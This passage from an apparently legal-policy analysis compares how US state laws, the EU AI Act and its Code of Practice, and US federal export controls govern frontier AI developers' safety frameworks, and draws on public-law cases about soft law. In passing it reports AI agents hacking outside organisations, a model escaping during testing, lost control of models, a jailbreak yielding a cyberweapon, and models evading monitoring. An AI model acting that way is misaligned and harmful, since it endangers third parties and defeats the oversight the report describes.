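SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and developers can meet its duty to report incidents by complying with an equivalent federal standard that California has approved. Illinois accepts compliance with an approved federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without creating a comparable duty to comply, American developers would again be free to ignore their frameworks, subject only to general law.

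### The statutes and the four tests

The state laws add the most on accessibility. Large developers must now publish a framework and explain changes and redactions. Some defects remain: a developer may keep a changed rule private for 30 days, incident reports are secret, and developers have no duty to reconcile the framework they publish under the law with a voluntary one.

These laws make companies' conduct modestly more foreseeable. A reader can be more confident that a company will keep a clear promise, because breaking it now carries a fine. But the California and Illinois laws do little to make promises clearer. New York's might, if the state's new office interprets the words "in detail" strictly and rejects frameworks that don't state how the company will respond when a threshold is reached.

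The laws limit a company's power to waive its rules quietly, and they give courts final authority to interpret those rules. They barely limit its power to choose or replace the rules. A company that wants to release a model its framework forbids can amend the framework first, publish its reasons within 30 days, and probably stay within the law. The statutes therefore fall well short of the standard for discretion in *Malone*, where the European Court called for limits that the holder of a power could not change at will.

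External review is stronger under these laws because an attorney general can demand evidence and ask a court for penalties, which no invited evaluator can do. In 2028, Illinois will add regular audits to look for breaches that outsiders cannot see. Both kinds of review happen mostly after a release, and neither assesses whether the company's thresholds are safe enough.

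## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes broad safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a company's own framework is one way to show that it meets them. A company that weakened its framework would still have the same duties. California's SB 53, by contrast, relies mainly on the framework that each company writes for itself.

### Four layers of rules

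The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. RGPD's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

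The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten detailed commitments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the independent experts who wrote it. Companies choose whether to sign, and each signatory then writes its own framework under the Code. The Commission has also issued *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which set out whom the duties cover and how it reads the Act's main terms. It says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

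Of these four layers, only the Act is law. Under *Article 53* of the Act and the matching rule in *Article 55*, a company may use an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The Code offers less than this presumption, since its own text states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that departs from the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to demonstrate compliance.

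A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission expects such a company to report its measures and suggests that it compare them with those in the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

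### What a signatory has to do

A company must tell the Commission when a model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. It must then complete its framework within four weeks, and no later than two weeks before release. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each one, and who is responsible for what. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

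The company then identifies risks. Every signatory must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

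Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public summary of its framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the full version contains them or OpenAI has departed from the Code.

Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and withhold or recall the model if necessary. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but as a signatory it has made this one to the Commission. Each company decides what counts as acceptable, which weakens the promise.

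By the day of release, the company gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies its main reasons for accepting the risks at once. If OpenAI followed the Code for Astra, the AI Office should have received an explanation of why the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

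Outside evaluators must also test the model before release. They may not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must give them enough access, time and computing power. A company can skip this step only if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. After release, it must offer free access to independent researchers, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. That is a better rule than the veto Anthropic held over one of METR's reviews, though it covers only tests of released models, not reviews of a company's private reasoning.

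A signatory reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss that casts doubt on it. The review must record any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it. The company must keep a dated log explaining any changes to the framework and send the AI Office the new text within five business days. It can make changes without permission or advance notice. It also updates the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

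The deadlines for reporting incidents run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

The cybersecurity entry expressly includes cyberattacks and does not require that anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would qualify under that wording, though it fell outside California's definition. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

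| Subject | What the Code settles | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four compulsory ones | Which others are systemic |
| Tiers | Measurable and based on capability | How many there are and where each begins |
| Acceptable risk | A justified test with a safety margin, and no going ahead if the model fails it | How much risk is acceptable and how wide the margin is |
| Security | Defence against insiders and against a team of about ten professionals with up to €1 million | Whether to defend against stronger attackers, such as states |
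| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluator to use, and what to do about the findings |
| Incidents | Deadlines and contents of reports | Whether its model was probably involved |

The Code thus settles most procedural questions but leaves the hardest substantive one to the company. The company's framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", however, and the Commission can still find that a tier is too lax to satisfy the Act. California's attorney general has no comparable ground for objecting to a threshold that is clear but reckless.

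### Enforcement and the courts

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists refusing access to a model and ignoring a measure the Commission has requested as grounds for a fine.

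The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of access. The Commission may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that employees have. It may make the company switch off logs that would show what the inspectors did. It can appoint outside experts, and when it judges their independence it considers any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission decides what it may see and can punish a refusal, whereas OpenAI decides what Transluce may see.

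The Commission's own discretion also needs limits. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Requiring necessity is stricter than the "expedient" test for searches in *Gillan*, but the Act does not say how dangerous a model must be. The conditions for emergency orders are clearer. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can block a release if the matter is urgent, the company appears to have broken the Act, and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

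Companies have substantial procedural rights. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read nearly all of the Commission's evidence unredacted if they keep it from their client. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

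The company can then go to the EU courts. *Article 101* of the Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. *Recital 169* confirms that the Court can also review every other Commission decision under the Act. If the company challenged a recall, the Court would examine whether the decision was lawful and would not normally substitute its own view of the risk for the Commission's.

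People exposed to the risk have much less recourse. A business that builds products on a model can complain about the model's developer, and people who work with the developer can report violations through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A citizen who thought the Commission had accepted a weak framework could rarely sue, because the EU treaties generally require a challenger to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually.

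### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as a last resort. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised recalls in connection with specific incidents.

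Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer or ordered a recall by early December.

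Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test with experimental models. The Commission has a good reply, since Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model. It could add that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase was probably meant for planned trials rather than an escape. If the lawyers who favour the exemption are right, the Code's promises about development would be entirely voluntary, because no duty in the Act would support them.

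Enforcement capacity may matter as much as legal scope. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The unit can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. But METR spent eleven weeks studying a single question at Anthropic and did not reach a firm answer.

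The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, does not appear to have changed the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

### Who may read the text

In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice considered what happens when private documents become part of the law. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. A private standards body had written them, and its members sold copies. The Commission refused in order to protect the body's commercial interests, including its copyright.

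The Court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because a manufacturer that follows one gains a presumption of compliance. Because the rule of law requires free access to the law, and people may need to read a standard to check whether a product meets it, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The decision made it very difficult to refuse a request for a standard, but it did not abolish copyright in standards or order the Commission to post them all online.

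The ruling will matter directly once a harmonised standard for frontier models exists. The Code is already free to read. The ruling probably does not cover a company's framework, because a framework describes one company's practice and gives nobody a presumption of compliance. The Court's reason for disclosure still has some force, because if the Commission relies on a framework to decide that a company has obeyed the law, outsiders need to read the framework to judge whether the Commission was right.

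Under the Code, the public may not be able to read a company's full safety framework. The AI Office receives it without redactions, while the company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may omit from the summary commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

### Is the Code really voluntary?

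The Parliament and the EU's member governments passed the Act but did not vote on the Code. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission judged it adequate. If companies cannot realistically ignore the Code, the Commission has in effect obtained binding rules without going through the legislative procedure.

Some evidence suggests that companies are under pressure to sign the Code. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that companies that do not sign can expect more scrutiny. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* argues that even the guidelines create a de facto standard.

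The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary and that companies may comply in other ways. It can add that the legislature provided for codes of practice in the Act. This is a good answer for most of the Code, which spells out duties that Article 55 already imposes, but it is less convincing where the Code goes further. For instance, Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not expressly require anyone outside the company to do it.

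Meta's refusal to sign the Code could show how much choice companies have about following it. If Meta tested a systemic-risk model thoroughly with its own staff and the Commission accepted this as adequate, the Code would be voluntary in practice. If the Commission insisted on outside evaluators, Meta could ask the Court whether the Act really requires them. The Commission could clarify this now by publishing examples of alternatives to the Code's measures that it would accept.

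### The four tests

Outsiders can easily find the general rules in EU law, but they have poor access to the framework that applies those rules to a particular model. The law also makes procedure fairly predictable, for example by setting the number of days a company has to report a cyberattack. A reader still cannot predict a close decision on whether to release a model, because each company defines acceptable risk for itself and may keep the details of its risk tiers confidential.

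The Act limits companies' discretion considerably better than the American state laws do. A company can rewrite its framework, but doing so does not release it from the duty to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can find the new version inadequate. However, the Act gives the Commission wide discretion, particularly over recalls, and the Court can review the Commission's decisions only after they are made.

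On paper, external review is stronger here than under anything else that now applies to frontier developers, because it combines compulsory access with large fines and an independent court. But it may come late, because the AI Office normally receives a developer's reasons for releasing a model on the day of release. Unless the Office has asked questions earlier, it will be reviewing a model that people are already using.

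## US federal control of model releases without published criteria

In June 2026 the US federal government used a confidential letter to make Anthropic withdraw two models and informally asked OpenAI to hold back another. Officials may well have had legal authority for the letter, but under *Malone* that is not enough if the law leaves unclear when they may use it. The European Commission can also stop a release, but it acts under a published statute that names grounds for action and a court to hear the company's challenge.

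### From a voluntary scheme to a withdrawal

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on AI and security, on 2 June. It told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework would let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

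The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a website on law and national security, pointed out that the president would have needed a statute to create one, and that the order invoked none.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

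The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

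Tech Policy Press reported about two weeks later that Commerce had eased the ban with a second letter, which exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026), and the models began to return on 1 July.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said it had limited the release at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quoted OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

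The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

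Conner calls this a licensing system in practice. He makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. No single step amounts to licensing, he argues, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models will treat the next request as an order. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly described the executive order as establishing involuntary preapproval.

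The description fits the events of June well, though two cases do not prove that every developer now needs permission. OpenAI agreed to a request, and outsiders do not know what would have happened if it had refused. Developers had less certainty in one respect than under ordinary licensing, where applicants can usually read the conditions for getting a licence.

### What a developer could have known in advance

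Before 12 June, Anthropic could consult the executive order, the export statute and its regulations, but none of them specified a level of cyber ability at which the government would stop a model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the list of controlled exports, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

The NSA's threshold is classified. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its own model was assessed, but the public cannot. The government is less open about its threshold than OpenAI, which at least publishes a description of its Critical threshold.

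Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government does not make these letters public, but Bloomberg published this one four days later.

A good adviser could have warned Anthropic that such letters exist, since Commerce had often used them to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It was much harder to predict that Commerce would apply one to people typing questions into a chatbot. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and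 had said that potential access alone does not count as a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce can reply that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because a competitor abroad can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a method known as distillation. Rozenshtein adds that some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. He considers the legal authority plausible, although he had supported Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon.

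Even a lawyer who accepted these theories could not have predicted which model Commerce would stop. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Sacks is right, Anthropic differed from its competitors because it had refused to repair a dangerous flaw. A rule requiring developers to promptly fix serious jailbreaks or suspend access would be sensible and easy to follow, but nobody had published one.

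### What limited the officials' choice

Both provisions that Commerce cited in the letter contain limits. One of them, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared. It also applied the ban to all foreign nationals, so even a Canadian student in Boston lost access.

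The other provision, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The rule on military intelligence may not require such a review, but to rely on section 4817, Commerce would presumably have to point to an earlier one that had identified technology of this kind.

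These limits are written down, but the executive order gives no criteria for the NSA director's threshold or for choosing trusted partners. Conner imagines an administration giving early access to one party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published text would not prevent it. The request to OpenAI had the fewest limits, because it formally compelled nothing and so needed no statutory basis.

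### Who could review the decision

Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act removes the usual way to challenge export controls in court. It exempts them from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment on new rules and let judges set aside arbitrary decisions. An affected company can ask the under secretary to reconsider, but he reports to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who sent the letter.

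Courts can still review some of these decisions. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded a specific limit in the statute, and thought the company was unlikely to succeed. Constitutional claims also remain possible. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable ban, arguing in part that using a model is not an export. Commerce lifted the ban a week later, which probably weakened the case because courts seldom decide disputes that have ended.

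OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had received no order, and the president's executive order expressly created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

### Two courts and one blacklisted company

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best example so far of courts reviewing federal security decisions about an AI company. The dispute concerns what the government and its contractors may buy, not what a developer may release. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes.

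Both statutes required the secretary to find in writing that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won most of its claims in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 27 August, but lost by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September.

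| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the evidence support the designation? | No, it was arbitrary | Yes, there was "ample support" |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have come first | Yes, prompt notice and a later hearing of its objections were enough |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated for criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

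The first row reflects the wording of the two statutes, so the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic posed a risk without contradicting each other on the law, but they did conflict on the constitutional questions.

The D.C. Circuit thought the Department could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform as needed, because its built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing tasks for government users and there had been a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. The California judge examined the record more closely. One refusal had occurred because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to resolve it. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The record contained nothing about what less intrusive measures the Department had considered.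 The day after the designation, a senior official had written to Anthropic about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

The California ruling is more persuasive on the facts, at least about sabotage, because a government that feared sabotage would hardly have kept negotiating to buy the product. On reliability, the D.C. Circuit reasonably answers that an army may refuse to depend on software that might decline an order. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the California judge agreed the Department was free to do, but it does not as easily justify barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department.

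The statutes set definite conditions that the California judge could check, unlike the police search power in *Gillan*. However, review was slow. The D.C. Circuit ruled more than six months after the designation, even on an expedited schedule. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

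On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

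### The case for secrecy and speed

The government can defend much of what it did. If the NSA published its tests, foreign states would learn which attacks worry it most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. A dangerous jailbreak can spread within hours, while public comment on a new rule takes months. Advance warning of a shutdown might also prompt attackers to use the model while they could.

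Courts accept a good deal of this. In *Leander*, a Swedish case on security vetting, the European Court of Human Rights held that foreseeability cannot mean the same in national security as in many other fields. It added in *Al-Nashif* that states need not list in detail everything that might lead them to deport someone as a threat, because threats vary and are hard to define in advance. The D.C. Circuit's rulings show that American courts also give the executive considerable discretion on security.

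Not all of the government's critics object to the power itself. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

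The judgments that relax foreseeability require safeguards in return. The limits on discretion in *Malone* apply even to secret powers, and *Al-Nashif* requires an independent body that can reject national security claims that have no reasonable basis in the facts or stretch the term beyond common sense. Neither judgment binds the United States, but the D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his decision. The court held that the company was still entitled to see the unclassified evidence and try to rebut it. To claim the same right, a developer would first have to show that a ban deprived it of constitutionally protected property or liberty. Even when the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in September, it relied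 on the fact that the Department had given its reasons promptly and heard the company's objections.

By that standard, an emergency could justify stopping Fable on 12 June without a hearing. It would not justify withholding the unclassified reasons during the 18 days before Commerce lifted the ban, or letting the department that imposed the ban decide an appeal against it. Officials could keep the NSA's test questions classified and still publish a general description of the abilities that make a model "covered", along with rules on who may delay its release, for how long, and how a developer can object. The administration had no emergency to cite in November, three months after it finished the framework.

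## What public law has learned from guidance and soft law

Public agencies do much of their work through guidance, meaning non-binding statements of how they read the law or intend to use their powers. The unpublished US framework for AI developers is an extreme case of this practice. Over several decades, courts have had to decide when a non-binding text can count as law, when its author must follow it, and when an agency is using it to avoid the normal rulemaking procedure.

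Safety frameworks raise similar problems, but the courts' answers only partly apply to them. An agency acts under powers that a legislature gave it for public purposes, so a court can require it to do what it said it would. A company usually owes the public no duty to follow its own framework.

### Texts without legal force can count as law

In the 1970s, prison staff in England stopped or delayed 64 letters, most of them from prisoners. The Prison Rules, which had legal force, let a governor stop any letter he considered "objectionable". The Home Secretary set out the details in standing orders and instructions, which governors had to follow although they were not law. Members of Parliament could read these directives but prisoners could not, although cards in their cells explained some of the restrictions.

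In *Silver and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that directives of this kind could help make the law foreseeable. Prison staff screened about ten million items of mail a year, and no statute could have covered every case. But the court took the directives into account only to the extent that prisoners knew what was in them.

One of the orders shows how much this mattered. It required prisoners to raise complaints about their treatment inside the prison system before writing about them to a lawyer or a Member of Parliament. The government conceded that prisoners could not have foreseen most of the decisions to stop letters under this rule. In November 1975, it issued a notice explaining the rule to them, and the Court held that the stopping of two later letters from a prisoner named Desmond Carne was foreseeable. Britain still lost over those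 letters because it did not dispute that stopping them had been unnecessary.

A published policy can also be clear enough for most cases but not for an important one. Debbie Purdy had multiple sclerosis and expected that she would one day want to end her life in Switzerland, where assisted suicide is lawful. Her husband was willing to help her travel, which could lead to up to fourteen years in prison in England. He could be prosecuted only if the Director of Public Prosecutions consented, and the Director would not disclose how he would decide. If the risk was high, Purdy meant to travel alone and die earlier, while she could still manage the journey.

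In *R (on the application of Purdy) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009), the House of Lords considered the Director's published code for all crimes, which listed seventeen common reasons to prosecute and nine not to. The judges treated the code as part of the law for the purposes of the European Convention on Human Rights and thought it adequate for most offences, but they found that it offered "almost no guidance at all" in a case like Purdy's. The Director had recently explained in public why he would not prosecute the parents of Daniel James, who had gone with their son to Switzerland after a rugby accident left him with a severe spinal injury. He had found that most of the factors in his code did not apply.

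The Director's lawyers argued that Purdy could now rely on that explanation as well as the code. The House of Lords disagreed, because the Director's reasons were specific to one family's case. For instance, nobody had stood to gain from James's death, so the decision gave little indication of how the Director would treat a relative who inherited money. The judges ordered him to publish a policy for cases of this kind and left its contents to him.

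These rulings help show that a safety framework can meet legal standards without being law. A voluntary text can be accessible and foreseeable if the people concerned can read it and it covers the decision they care about. *Purdy* also shows a limit of building up a practice case by case. OpenAI's account of why it released Astra is useful in the same way as the Director's account of the James case, but it concerns one model with one set of test results. To guide readers on the next model, OpenAI would have to turn its reasons into general factors, such as how much weight it gives to a model's ability to evade monitoring.

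The House of Lords could order the Director to write a policy because he was using a statutory power that affected Purdy's private life. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable claim to an explanation of what the company means by "acceptable levels" of risk. The directives in *Silver* also only filled in the details of a statute, whereas a voluntary framework rests on the company's general freedom to do business.

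### Who, where, and on what conditions

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned people's faces in public places, and software compared the faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, who lived in the area and was not on a watchlist, challenged two uses of the system, on a shopping street and at an arena. He lost in the lower court, partly because the judges thought the force could improve its policies while it was testing the system.

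The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) reversed that part of the ruling. The judges agreed that a police force's own published policies could count as law, but found two gaps in them. The watchlist could include people wanted by the courts, suspects, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. On location, the force could cite only a statement that it had used the system at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described past use without limiting where the police could use the system.

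The judges liked that the system almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match the watchlist, but they had a similar concern here and wanted the police to require deletion instead of just describing it. They also rejected the idea that a trial of new technology deserved more patience, because an interference with privacy was either in accordance with the law or not.

London's police reviewed and replaced their own policy in 2024 after a legal challenge began. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, was a community worker whom the police had stopped near London Bridge because the system mistook him for his brother. The High Court upheld the new policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

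| | South Wales, 2017–18 | London, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the police look for? | Several groups, including anyone about whom they want intelligence | Listed categories of people, which depend on the purpose of the operation |
| Where may they use the cameras? | No stated limit | Crime and missing-person hotspots, protected events and sites, or places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be |
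| What must happen first? | A commander approves "wherever possible"; otherwise an inspector does | An officer applies in writing, and another authorises the operation after assessing whether it is proportionate |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The claimants argued that the new policy still gave the police too much freedom. Their expert calculated that officers could place cameras in 85 per cent of London, a figure he later reduced to 62 per cent. The High Court considered both figures irrelevant, because a wide power can be lawful if clear conditions prevent officials from using it arbitrarily. It also accepted a rule that allowed the police to identify hotspots partly from "operational experience". In context, this meant the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge of where crime was high or rising, not one officer's hunch. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of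 facial recognition* (Starkey, GB News, 2026) reported that the claimants planned to appeal.

The two police cases provide a practical way to read a safety framework. "Who" and "where" correspond to which models a rule covers and which uses of them it restricts. A reader can then ask whether each statement sets a condition or, like OpenAI's account of how it has treated doubtful models, only describes what the company does.

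*Thompson* also helps distinguish acceptable from unacceptable judgment. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about whether a model is Critical resembles "operational experience", because the framework ties it to a described ability and to evidence. OpenAI's judgment about whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" is closer to the South Wales watchlist, because the framework does not tie it to anything.

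The court's impatience with pilot schemes is harder to apply to companies. Judges treat the legal test as pass or fail because someone's rights depend on the answer, and no such right depends on a voluntary framework. A company can therefore reasonably get some credit for a first attempt. Still, *Bridges* weakens the argument that new technology in itself excuses a vague rule. South Wales Police could have filled the gaps in their policies on the first day, because those gaps had nothing to do with uncertainty about how well the software worked.

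The judges in *Thompson* did not consider whether London's police used facial recognition too much, because the claimants had not raised that question. A safety framework could likewise pass this kind of review and still permit too much.

### Publishing a policy can bind its author

Joseph Accardi, an Italian living in New York, asked the US government in 1948 to suspend his deportation. The Attorney General's own regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to decide such requests using its own judgment. Accardi alleged that, before the Board rejected his request, the Attorney General had circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport that included Accardi.

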